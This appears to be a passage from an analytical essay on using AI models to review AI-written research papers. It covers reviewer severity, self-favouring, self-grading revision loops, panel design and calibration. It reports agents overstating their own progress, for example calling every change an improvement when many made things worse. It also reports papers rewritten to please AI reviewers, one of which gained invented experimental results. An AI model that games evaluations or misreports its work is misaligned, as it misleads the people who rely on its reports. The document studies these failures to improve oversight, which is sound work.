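Zhang and colleagues warn that a single model's self-evaluation "drifts toward the reviewer's own bias". Their evidence shows a fixed difference in severity between reviewers, with Kimi Code scoring about 1.5 points above the three-reviewer average and Codex about 1.3 below it. It can't show change over time, which is what "drift" usually means in research on human examiners, because it comes from one set of reviews in which each agent scored each finished paper once.

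Severity can also change over time, as it did between versions of Claude Opus. An operator has to score the same papers on two dates to detect this. A fixed offset in severity can be measured once and subtracted, but an operator has to keep measuring one that changes.

### Asking the same model several times

Averaging five reviews of a paper from the same model reduces the effect of variation between runs. It doesn't correct for the model's overall severity or any consistent bias for or against that paper, because all five reviews share them.

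The variance shares from Sunkavalli's essay study give a sense of how little this helps. If the total variance of single scores is 100, then with *n* reviews by one model the unwanted part (severity, reactions to particular essays and variation between runs) is

16.7 + 14.3 + 7.8 / n

That is 38.8 for one review and 32.6 for five, a reduction of 16%. Even an unlimited number of reviews would remove only 20%.

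There are fewer figures for papers, but they are similar. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two outside models each reviewed a set of AI-written papers twice. Gemini's two scores for the same paper differed by 0.4 points on average, and Muse Wonder's by 0.6. On the paper where the two models disagreed most, one gave a 6 out of 10 and the other a 4.

According to Yamada and colleagues, The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer by default has OpenAI's o4-mini write five separate reviews of a paper. The model then acts as area chair, reads the five reviews and writes a final one with a decision. The researchers compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones. For a human comparison, they used an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, where two committees judged the same submissions.

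| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer gets right with the share of rejected papers it gets right. On this measure, the Automated Reviewer is as good as the human reviewers. But unlike them, it errs towards acceptance, and it accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected.

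The published rates also show how many papers it would accept in total. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the older papers in the sample, so the Automated Reviewer's share is

0.35 × 0.83 + 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.58

For the 2025 papers, the share is 66%, while ICLR accepted 44%. The human figures come from a different conference, so the comparison with them is rough. The gap between the Automated Reviewer and ICLR's decisions doesn't depend on those figures, and it is there after five reviews and a summary.

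When papers must reach a pass mark, averaging repeated reviews can even make leniency more harmful. Suppose a paper deserves a 5.5, the pass mark is 6, and the reviewer is one point too lenient. If the reviewer's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the paper wrongly passes 69% of the time on one review and 87% of the time on the average of five. Random variation sometimes pushes a single score below the pass mark, but this happens less often with an average.

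Yamada and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to score papers written with many different models, and found that newer models wrote better ones. Constant leniency does not affect this comparison, because one reviewer scored all the papers. But a preference for papers written with OpenAI's models would distort it, and more reviews from o4-mini could not reveal that preference.

### Revising until the score is high enough

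An agent that grades its own work leniently can also do less of it. In ResearchArena, an agent stops revising its idea, experiments or paper once the score it gives itself reaches a set threshold, or after three rounds. Many other systems use a similar check. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, the built-in reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the author.

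Suppose that the mark is 6 and that the agents grade their drafts as strictly as they graded finished papers. Both assumptions are hypothetical. Subtracting each reviewer's leniency shows what a 6 from that agent is worth on the scale of the three-reviewer average:

| Agent | Leniency | A self-score of 6 corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | +1.48 | 4.5 |
| Claude Code | −0.22 | 6.2 |
| Codex | −1.26 | 7.3 |

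Under the same written rule, Kimi Code could stop at a draft that the average reviewer would score 4.5, while Codex would need one that scored 7.3. No paper in the experiment averaged more than 6.00, so Codex would nearly always use all three rounds.

These figures account only for general severity, not self-favouring. If Codex also gave its drafts the surplus of 1.35 that it gave its finished papers, its effective mark would fall to about 6, close to Claude Code's. Kimi Code, which showed almost no self-favouring, would stay at about 4.5. Self-favouring would again offset some of Codex's severity, and Kimi Code would still have the easiest test.

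### What the gains in self-scores show

Zhang and colleagues recorded how the agents' own scores changed with each round of revision:

| Stage | Agent | Average change | Score rose | Score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Claude Code | +2.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Idea | Codex | +0.4 | 35% | 15% | 51% |
| Idea | Kimi Code | +3.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Experiments | Claude Code | +2.2 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
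| Experiments | Codex | +2.0 | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Experiments | Kimi Code | +2.2 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Paper | Claude Code | 0.0 | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Paper | Codex | +1.5 | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| Paper | Kimi Code | +1.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

Their conclusion that revision works well for ideas and experiments but does little for the writing fits Claude Code, but not Codex or Kimi Code. Those two both raised their paper scores by about a point and a half, and Codex barely raised its idea scores.

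A bigger problem is that all of these gains come from scores the author model gave its own work. They can be misleading for reasons other than constant leniency, which affects the scores before and after a revision equally and so cancels out.

One problem is that an agent revises only after a low score, and some low scores are bad luck. Suppose a draft deserves a 5 but is equally likely to get a 4 or a 6, and the pass mark is 6. Every draft that gets a 4 is revised. If the revision changes nothing, half of these drafts will still get a 6 on the next grading. In the log, scores would rise in 50% of revision rounds and never fall, with an average gain of one point. After three rounds of revision, 15 out of 16 drafts would have passed.

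This kind of noise could explain the small gain in Codex's idea scores. It is less likely to explain gains of two or three points in nearly every round, which probably come partly from real repairs.

An agent is also likely to fix only the faults it noticed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a blind spot in which a model corrects an error a user shows it but overlooks the identical error in its own earlier output. If the same model then scores the revision, it will probably overlook the error again and give a higher score because the faults it listed are gone.

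Large gains in an agent's own scores are poor evidence of a good paper. Kimi Code's self-scores had the largest or joint largest gains at every stage, yet all three reviewers ranked its papers last. Its experiment scores rose in 91% of rounds, but Zhang and colleagues found mismatches with the code or results in more than three-quarters of its papers. This doesn't prove that revision failed, because the first drafts may have been even worse.

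In a small pilot, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared an agent's judgement of its own work with measured results. The agent repeatedly changed its work, and a group of simulated users, whom the agent could not inspect, determined whether each change had helped. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them.

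A stricter judge that read the full work and the changes did better, but 44% of the changes it accepted still made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the work itself contained everything needed to check success, the same judge made no false acceptances. Self-review is therefore more credible for questions that can be settled from the files, such as whether the code runs, than for a paper's significance. Newer systems seem to reflect this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that nearly all the recent systems it surveyed base their critique on an outside signal, such as running the code or searching the literature.

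### Keeping the version with the best score

Some loops produce several versions and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the version's quality because it is partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even with an impartial grader.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation of scores on tasks with known right answers, such as maths problems. Models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the loop adopted the best version if it beat the current one on a small selection set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points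 higher.

Most of the rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them, depending on the setting, improved on the instructions they were meant to replace. A harmful change can be accepted only if random error in its measured score outweighs the harm. For a change that lowers the true score by one standard error, Hu and Tang calculate that the average error among accepted cases is 1.53 standard errors. On average, those accepted changes would appear to raise the score by about half a standard error when they actually lowered it by one.

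Their remedy is to score the first and current versions on 64 questions that play no part in selection. This removes the average bias, although a single estimate can still be off by about 6 points. The equivalent in paper grading is to score the first and last drafts with a reviewer that took no part in the loop.

### Revision guided by a separate reviewer

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, compared self-revision with revision guided by a separate AI reviewer. They took 30 ICLR submissions by human authors, 25 of them rejected and 5 narrowly accepted, and had an agent revise each one for five rounds. The agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but it had to keep the paper's central idea. It worked under three conditions:

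| Condition | Guidance in round 1 | Guidance in rounds 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human start | The original ICLR reviews | A new AI review of the latest version |
| AI start | An AI review of the original | A new AI review of the latest version |
| Self-revision | A fixed prompt to review its own paper | The same prompt |

The agent kept its full history, but the reviewer saw only the current manuscript, without earlier drafts, reviews or scores. The reviewer therefore couldn't reward the agent simply for following earlier review advice.

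Scores rose much more for papers with a separate reviewer than for self-revised papers, and the two reviewer-guided conditions ended at nearly the same score. But the same reviewer gave both the advice and the scores. The guided agent could read that reviewer's objections and its previous score, while the self-revising agent saw neither. The comparison therefore favours the guided papers even if the real improvements were equal.

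The self-revising agent also had much weaker instructions. Its prompt asked only for the most significant weaknesses and a list of improvements. The separate reviewer followed a fixed series of steps, searched an index of about a million papers and checked its own factual statements. Some of the separate reviewer's advantage may come from this more thorough procedure, which a model could also use on its own work in a fresh session.

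The Stanford reviewer scored every version from the human-start condition, and the agent never saw those scores. It also found an improvement:

| Reviewer | Original papers | Best revision | Gain | Best revisions scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer that gave the advice | 5.37 | 6.53 | +1.16 | 30 of 30 |
| Stanford reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | +0.65 | 19 of 30 |

This is good evidence that the papers improved under guidance. The smaller gain in the Stanford reviewer's scores doesn't necessarily mean half the improvement was false, because the two reviewers may spread their scores differently. But the Stanford reviewer didn't score the self-revised papers, so there is no outside evidence that guided revision beat self-revision.

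The gains in the table also use each paper's best revision, which brings back the winner's curse. Vats and colleagues published the full series of scores from their own reviewer for ten randomly chosen papers. One paper started at 5 and then got 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5, which counts as a gain of one point. The averages over the ten papers, calculated from those series, are:

| Version | Mean score | Change from original |
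|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 | |
| After round 1 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| After round 5 | 5.8 | +0.5 |
| Best of the five revisions | 6.6 | +1.3 |

Choosing the best version after the fact accounts for more than half of the apparent gain in these papers. The scores of one paper's five revisions typically had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If all of that were noise, the best of the five scores would exceed their average by more than a point without any improvement in the paper. This is an extreme case, because some of the variation must come from real changes to the papers. The score after the last round is a fairer measure. It rose by 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.4 across ten papers.

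The types of weaknesses the agent resolved are more informative than the scores. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 in the novelty or significance of the idea. Real revision could plausibly produce this pattern, since the agent could run a missing experiment but had instructions not to replace the central idea.

Human judgments provide stronger evidence that such a loop can help. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model rewrite the text of papers without changing their results. It searched for scoring criteria that predict citations, then used those criteria both to guide the rewriting and to select the best version. The loop's own scores therefore have the weaknesses described above, but human experts outside the loop preferred the revised paper to the original 79% of the time. Their preference is evidence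 that the rewriting improved the papers' presentation, the only thing the system was allowed to change.

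## Building a panel of reviewers and combining their scores

A panel avoids the worst problem of self-grading because all authors face the same reviewers. It keeps that advantage only if the operator carefully chooses who reviews what and how to combine the scores. In ResearchArena, discarding the self-reviews leaves each author with a different set of reviewers, and Codex moves into first place because of differences in reviewer severity rather than the quality of its papers. Correcting for severity moves it back to second.

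Severity is fairly easy to correct. Errors that all the reviewers share are much harder, because they survive every way of combining the scores.

### Which models to include

Panel members don't need to be equally strict, because differences in severity cancel out of the ranking if every member scores the same papers. It matters more that each member can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper the same rating, as GPT-6 Astra did on Guo's form, adds almost nothing to a ranking.

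The panel members should also come from different developers. In the medical rankings, a model from the author's family favoured an answer almost as much as the author did, so two reviewers from one developer could both favour that developer's papers. Reviewers that wrote none of the papers are better still, because they can't favour their own work.

The variance shares from Sunkavalli's essays give an idea of how much a mix of models helps. For a ranking, only the models' reactions to particular essays (14.3% of the variance) and variation between runs (7.8%) matter. After three reviews, what remains of them is

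one model, three runs: 14.3 + 7.8 / 3 = 16.9

three models, one run each: (14.3 + 7.8) / 3 = 7.4

Five models would leave 4.4. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent of each other, which is doubtful for AI reviewers.

### Full crossing or rotation

The safest arrangement is a full crossing, in which every reviewer scores every paper. It also requires the most reviews, equal to the number of papers times the number of reviewers. Sending each paper to one randomly chosen reviewer requires fewer, but an author's papers may then go to the strict reviewer more often by chance.

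*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a compromise in which the judges take turns. It studied benchmarks on which AI systems answer questions and AI judges score the answers. With *n* questions, *K* judges and a budget of *B* judge calls per question, the variance of a system's mean score depends on how much its answers to the same question vary (σβ²), how much the judges differ in severity (σγ²) and the remaining noise (σε²). It also depends on differences between questions, but that term is the same for every arrangement of judges.

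| Arrangement | Answers scored per question | Variance of the system's mean |
|---|---|---|
| All judges score each answer | B / K | (K σβ² + σε²) / (nB) |
| One random judge per answer | B | (σβ² + σγ² + σε²) / (nB) |
| Judges take turns | B | (σβ² + σε²) / (nB) |

With random assignment, severity adds to the variance because some systems happen to draw more lenient judges than others. When judges take turns, each one scores an equal share of every system's answers, so their differences in severity average out. Having all the judges score each answer also averages out these differences, but the same budget then covers fewer answers. By the formulas in the table, taking turns never gives a higher variance than either of the other methods.

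The proof counts only judge calls as a cost and treats extra answers as free. That is reasonable for chatbot replies but not for research papers, which took the ResearchArena agents hours to produce. If the number of papers is fixed at *N* per author, a full crossing gives the more precise mean:

full crossing: σβ² / N + σε² / (KN)

taking turns: (σβ² + σε²) / N

Rotating reviewers across papers saves money but makes the estimates somewhat less precise. In ResearchArena, each agent made three attempts at every topic, so each reviewer could have graded one attempt per topic from each author. That would have needed 117 reviews instead of 351, with the same expected mean for each author. But each cell of the reviewer-by-author table would have rested on 13 papers instead of 39, and the standard error of a self-favouring estimate would have grown from about 0.3 to 0.55.

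Rotation also makes the scores of individual papers incomparable, because a paper sent to Kimi Code would score 2.8 points higher on average than the same paper sent to Codex. The method is therefore suitable for comparing authors but not for picking the best papers.

The operator should shuffle the papers before starting the rotation, because a list sorted by topic might otherwise give one reviewer most of the papers on a particular subject. The papers don't have to divide evenly among the reviewers. With 40 papers and three reviewers, one reviewer scores one extra paper, and even if that reviewer is 1.5 points too lenient, the author's mean rises by only about 0.04.

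Zhu and colleagues tested the arrangements with five models that both answered the questions and judged the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, they allowed five judge calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Arrangement | Different model ranked first | Rank correlation with the full panel |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | 0.72 |
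| One random judge per answer | 33% | 0.96 |
| All five judges per answer | 27% | 0.97 |
| Judges take turns | 20% | 0.98 |

On a second benchmark, of simulated mental health conversations, using a single judge changed which model ranked first 20% of the time, and the other three arrangements never did. Using more than one judge therefore matters more than how the judges divide the work.

These results show how few scores rotation needs to reproduce the full panel's ranking, but not whether that ranking is right. Rotation also doesn't remove self-favouring, because each model still scored a fifth of its own answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the five models, came last in the panel's ranking but tied for first by its own scores.

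### Whether models should review their own papers

The simplest way to remove self-favouring is to discard self-reviews. In ResearchArena this leaves two reviews per paper, and the raw means become 4.55 for Claude Code, 4.85 for Codex and 2.55 for Kimi Code. Claude Code and Codex were practically tied when self-reviews were included, but Codex now seems to have a clear lead.

Excluding self-reviews helps Codex because it is the strictest reviewer. Only Claude Code and Kimi Code then review its papers, while Codex still reviews the other authors' papers. Kimi Code is at a disadvantage because its papers lose their most lenient reviewer.

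The six scores that agents gave one another's papers put the leniency of Claude Code at −0.13, Codex at −1.53 and Kimi Code at +1.67. Subtracting the average leniency of the two reviewers each author is left with corrects the means:

| Author | Remaining reviewers | Their average leniency | Raw mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Codex, Kimi Code | +0.07 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Codex | Claude Code, Kimi Code | +0.77 | 4.85 | 4.08 |
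| Kimi Code | Claude Code, Codex | −0.83 | 2.55 | 3.38 |

Claude Code is now first by 0.40. If all models review all papers but their own, and each has written the same number, one formula gives the same result:

corrected mean = M + (K − 1) / (K(K − 2)) × [ (K − 1)(A − M) + (R − M) ]

*A* is the mean score a model's papers received from the other models, *R* is the mean score that model gave to the others' papers, *M* is the mean of all these scores and *K* is the number of models. For Codex, *A* is 4.85, *R* is 2.40 and *M* is 3.983, so the corrected mean is 3.983 + ⅔ × (2 × 0.867 − 1.583) = 4.08. Codex is a strict reviewer and its *A* includes no scores from itself, so its low *R* lowers the corrected mean to compensate.

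Claude Code's lead of 0.40 over Codex is a weighted average of a direct and an indirect comparison. In the direct comparison, Kimi Code reviewed both sets of papers and scored Claude Code's 0.5 higher. In the indirect comparison, Codex scored Claude Code's papers 1.0 above Kimi Code's, and Claude Code scored Codex's papers 0.8 above Kimi Code's, which gives Claude Code a lead of 0.2. The direct comparison gets twice the weight because it uses two cells instead of four, which makes it more precise.

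If each cell has a standard error of about 0.2, the lead has a standard error of about 0.23. A lead of 0.40 is less than two standard errors, so we still can't be sure which of the two wrote the better papers. However, the correction shows that Codex's apparent lead of 0.30 in the raw means came from the choice of reviewers.

The same thing happens in the MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues published. Applying the formula to their table gives these means for the top three models:

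| Model | All five judges | Without its own judgements | Corrected for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |

Gemini was the most lenient judge, so removing each model's judgements of its own papers left Gemini's papers with only harsher judges and dropped it from first place to third. Correcting for severity put it back in first. The distortion equals the excluded judge's leniency divided by *K* − 1, where *K* is the number of judges. It shrinks as the panel grows, but with five judges it was still large enough to change the order.

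Excluding self-reviews loses useful information if a model had good reasons for the scores it gave its own papers. Codex, for example, may have scored its own papers higher because they matched their files. It is still better for an operator to collect self-reviews and leave them out of the final score than not to collect them, because they are needed to measure self-favouring.

### Means, medians and standardised scores

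When three reviewers differ consistently in severity, using the median to guard against extreme reviewers just selects the middle reviewer's score. In the table of mean scores, Claude Code is in the middle for all three authors, so the medians are 4.6, 4.0 and 3.2, the same scores it gave. Claude Code is also one of those authors. Individual papers vary more, so it would not decide every score, but it would still have far more influence than the other two reviewers.

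Voting rules have the same weakness. If a paper passes when two of three reviewers accept it, the second-strictest reviewer usually decides the outcome. If all three must accept it, the strictest usually does.

The median works better once the operator has subtracted each reviewer's leniency. After this adjustment, Codex's papers score 4.13 from Claude Code, 5.43 from Codex and 4.03 from Kimi Code. The median is 4.13, so Codex's high score for its own papers has almost no effect.

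| Rule | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three reviewers | 4.57 | 4.53 | 3.37 |
| Mean without self-reviews | 4.55 | 4.85 | 2.55 |
| Median of all three reviewers | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mean without self-reviews, corrected for severity | 4.48 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Median after correcting for severity | 4.53 | 4.13 | 3.33 |

The last two rules give nearly the same results, although one discards the self-reviews and the other keeps them. The first row comes from rounded cell means, so it differs slightly from the averages of the individual papers.

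Another common method is to standardise each reviewer's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in severity and stops a reviewer that uses a wide range of scores from dominating the average. It works well when every reviewer scores every paper and no reviewer favours its own papers.

Standardising assumes that every reviewer scored equally good papers, which isn't true when self-reviews are excluded. Kimi Code's own papers were the weakest, so leaving them out raises the average score it gives and makes it look more lenient than it is. Subtracting each reviewer's mean from the six remaining scores still puts Claude Code first, but its lead over Codex is 0.30 instead of 0.40, and its lead over Kimi Code is 0.83 instead of 1.10. This method shrinks every gap between authors by a quarter when there are three models, but would shrink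 them by only about 6% with five.

Model-based correction avoids this by estimating severity and quality together. It treats each score as the sum of paper quality and reviewer leniency, and estimates both from all the scores except self-reviews. For ResearchArena, it gives the corrected means of 4.48, 4.08 and 3.38. Like the Rasch model, it can handle missing reviews but can't correct a reviewer whose severity depends on the paper.

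If every reviewer scores every paper and no reviewer wrote any of them, the plain mean is enough to rank the papers. If some reviewers are also authors, the operator should exclude self-reviews and correct for differences in reviewer severity.

### Where to set the pass mark

In a full crossing, the panel's average leniency adds the same amount to every paper's mean, so it cancels out of the ranking. It still affects which papers reach a fixed mark. A paper passes if

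quality > pass mark − overall level − average leniency of the panel

so a more lenient panel lets in weaker papers under the same rule. Going by the three ResearchArena reviewers' overall means, a panel of Claude Code and Codex would give the 117 papers an average of 3.42, while a panel of Claude Code and Kimi Code would give the same papers 4.82.

A small change in the mark can make a big difference. Zhang and colleagues list the mean score of every paper, so it is easy to count how many would reach a given mark:

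| Pass mark | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 34 | 39 | 19 | 92 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 28 | 3 | 56 |
| 5.0 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| 6.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Codex has the most passing papers when the pass mark is 4.5, but only 2 to Claude Code's 14 when it is 5.0, because Codex's scores cluster just below 5.0. If the panel became half a point stricter, a pass mark of 4.5 would have roughly the effect that 5.0 has now. A fixed mark, such as the average score of 4.0 that Agents4Science used to pick papers for human review, therefore has a clear meaning only for a particular panel.

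An operator can avoid this by accepting a fixed share of the papers, which makes the panel's overall severity irrelevant. But the operator would then accept the best papers even if none is good. At ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4%, the operator would accept 32 of the 117 papers, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference.

### Correcting scores with anchor papers

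A fixed mark can have a stable meaning if the operator ties the panel's scores to human ones. This requires anchor papers, which have trusted human scores. The simplest correction subtracts the reviewer's average excess over the human scores on the anchors. Linear equating also adjusts the spread:

corrected score = H + (s(H) / s(R)) × (score − R)

*H* and *R* are the mean scores that the human reviewers and the AI reviewer gave the anchors, and *s(H)* and *s(R)* are the standard deviations of those scores. A third method, equipercentile equating, replaces each AI score with the human score at the same percentile.

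Sunkavalli tested all three on the Portuguese school essays by calibrating each model on some essays and measuring its error on 400 others. The error is the root-mean-square distance from the human marks, averaged over the models, on a scale of 1,000 points:

| Correction | Anchors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtracting the average excess | 10 | 167 |
| Subtracting the average excess | 30 | 162 |
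| Subtracting the average excess | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

With 30 anchor essays, the simple correction gives over 90% of the improvement it gives with 100. Linear equating did slightly better, but the difference was not reliable. Equipercentile equating has too many values to estimate from so few essays.

More anchors help so little because most of the remaining error isn't severity. If a model's disagreements with human markers about individual essays have a standard deviation of *s*, the error after correction with *n* anchors should be about

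s × √(1 + 1/n)

With *s* at 160, this gives errors of 168, 163 and 161 for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, very close to the measured values. Even with unlimited anchors, the error would be 160.

The correction matters most when there is a pass mark. With 100 anchors and a pass mark of 600, the share of essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Overall, the share with the wrong result fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help, even after calibration.

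Part of this error may come from the anonymous human marks. Two trained raters marked one of the English sets. By one rater's standard, the uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays, with a median of 66%, while the other rater wrongly failed 4%.

Research papers may need more or fewer anchors than essays, depending on how much the reviewers disagree about individual papers. The anchors should be similar in quality to the papers being graded, because a model's severity can change with quality. This is difficult for AI-written papers, since most papers with public human scores were written by humans.

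### Checking for changes between model versions

An anchor correction applies only to the model version that scored the anchors. Going by the essay study, a school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its students' results fall by 133 points even if their writing was just as good. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed this false decline on average but left a typical error of about 7 points in any single use.

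An operator can detect such a change by having both versions score the same anchor essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points in Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. Watching for a drop in agreement with the human marks was less efficient and didn't show whether the model had become stricter or more lenient.

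The right number of anchors depends on the smallest change that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d*, when the differences between the versions' scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the operator needs about

m = 8 × (s / d)²

If *s* is 1.5 points on the ten-point scale, detecting a one-point shift takes 18 papers and detecting a half-point shift takes 72.

A provider can also withdraw access to a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. The researcher noticed because a fixed set of 12 test essays suddenly returned errors. Losing a member changes a panel's average severity. Without Codex, the ResearchArena panel's mean score would rise from 4.18 to 4.82, so the operator would have to recalibrate the pass mark.

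### How much AI reviewers share

The more similar the reviewers are, the more of their errors survive averaging.

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, and counted a match when both made the same point about the same part of the paper. AI reviewers matched on 21% of pairs and human reviewers on 3%, partly because AI reviewers made fewer criticisms. They could list at most five and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. Two reviews that made exactly the same points would match on only about 24% of pairs at the AI average and 11% at the human average. AI reviewers reach nearly 90% of their rough maximum and human reviewers less than a third of theirs, so the difference remains large.

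Extra AI reviewers therefore bring fewer new criticisms. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer made, and three together raised 46%. If each had the same independent 27% chance of raising every point, three would have reached 61%. Some of the shortfall may come from points that are hard for any AI reviewer to find. The three commented on the same parts of the paper as the human reviewers in 83% of cases, but often made a different complaint.

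Good reviewers should find the same serious flaws, so overlap isn't necessarily a fault. The scientists who checked the reviews judged over 80% of each AI reviewer's criticisms correct. But they also found mistakes that recurred across models, most often demands that ignored the norms of the paper's field. Adding another model with the same knowledge gap would make such a demand look better supported.

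*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49, while those of two human reviewers correlated at 0.14. The AI scores correlated with the human ones at 0.15. Both models were also more lenient than the human reviewers, with mean scores of 7.3 and 6.1 against 4.3, but a difference in means doesn't affect the correlations.

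These numbers give a rough idea of how much of the models' agreement comes from qualities that human reviewers also see. If those qualities were all that the reviewers had in common, the correlation between the two models would be

r(GPT, human) × r(Claude, human) / r(human, human) = 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.22

The actual 0.49 is more than twice as high, so the models must have something else in common, although with only 60 papers the size of the excess is very uncertain. They could share a bias, or they could be detecting real strengths and flaws that human reviewers tend to overlook.

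At least some of it is probably bias. Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers to please AI reviewers, without any new research, and the scores rose by 0.45 points on average. They inspected five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly changes in style, such as more confident abstracts, though one had gained a section of invented experimental results. If every member of a panel rewards such changes, averaging their scores won't remove the bias.

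### Whether agreement shows that the scores are right

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, used agreement between reviewers as evidence of reliability. They compared 75 papers by five automated research systems, all working from the same 15 proposals. Fifteen of the papers came from FARS, a commercial system that had also written the proposals. The other 60 came from CycleResearcher, Data-to-Paper and two versions of The AI Scientist. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored every paper from 1 to 5.

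Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, while GPT-5.4's scores correlated with each of theirs at only about 0.32. The researchers took the high correlation as a sign that the scores capture real quality and suggested that GPT-5.4 was applying different criteria.

The correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores mostly reflects one easy distinction, between the FARS papers and everything else. In the published scores, Claude gave all 60 papers from the other four systems a 1, and Gemini gave 59 of them a 1, while nearly all the FARS papers got a 2 or more from both. Among the 15 FARS papers alone, the correlation calculated from the same scores is only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few papers.

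GPT-5.4's correlations with the other reviewers are low because it gave a 2 to more than 60 of the 75 papers, leaving little variation to match their scores. The few FARS papers it rated a 3 also got at least a 3 from both Gemini and Claude. Across the 15 FARS papers, GPT-5.4's correlation with each of the other two reviewers is about 0.5, higher than their correlation with each other. That sample is too small to show that GPT-5.4 is more reliable, but it gives no reason to treat GPT-5.4 as an outlier.

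All three models may well be right that the FARS papers were better. FARS had 160 graphics processors for its experiments, while the other systems ran on the much older GPT-4o. But the models would also agree if they only preferred FARS's clearer writing, which was its highest-scoring dimension. There were no human scores to tell these explanations apart.

Two reviewers that rank the same papers very differently can't both be accurate, but high agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when the reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistakes. An operator should calculate agreement separately for each author's papers, so that obvious differences between authors don't inflate it, and check whether the reviewers use enough of the scale for the correlation to be meaningful.

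## Checking reviewers against evidence outside the panel

A strict reviewer can be just as wrong as a lenient one, and reviewers that agree may be making the same mistake. An operator needs evidence from outside the panel to tell whether a reviewer is right. They can compare the reviewer's scores with human decisions, check its reviews against the code and results behind the papers, or plant errors in papers and count how many it finds.

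So far, the best models find most planted errors, but even six models together miss about one in six. Better presentation can also raise a paper's score when its evidence stays the same.

### Human decisions

Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 ICLR 2025 papers, 100 that the conference had accepted and 100 that it had rejected:

| Mean score from | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Gap |
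|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer | 5.59 | 5.34 | 0.25 |
| Human reviewers | 6.54 | 5.02 | 1.52 |

The gap of 0.25 is more than two standard errors from zero, so the tool does detect some difference. But based on the published standard deviations, it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The comparison favours the human reviewers, because ICLR based its decisions partly on their scores. Jiang and Ng, who built the tool, make the same point about their own test of it in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. On 147 ICLR 2025 submissions, a single human score ranked accepted papers above rejected ones 84% of the time, and the tool's score did so 75% of the time. The tool's scores also correlated with one human reviewer's (0.42) about as well as two human reviewers' scores did with each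 other (0.41). The tool did much better here than in Zhang and colleagues' test, possibly because the samples or the version of the tool differed.

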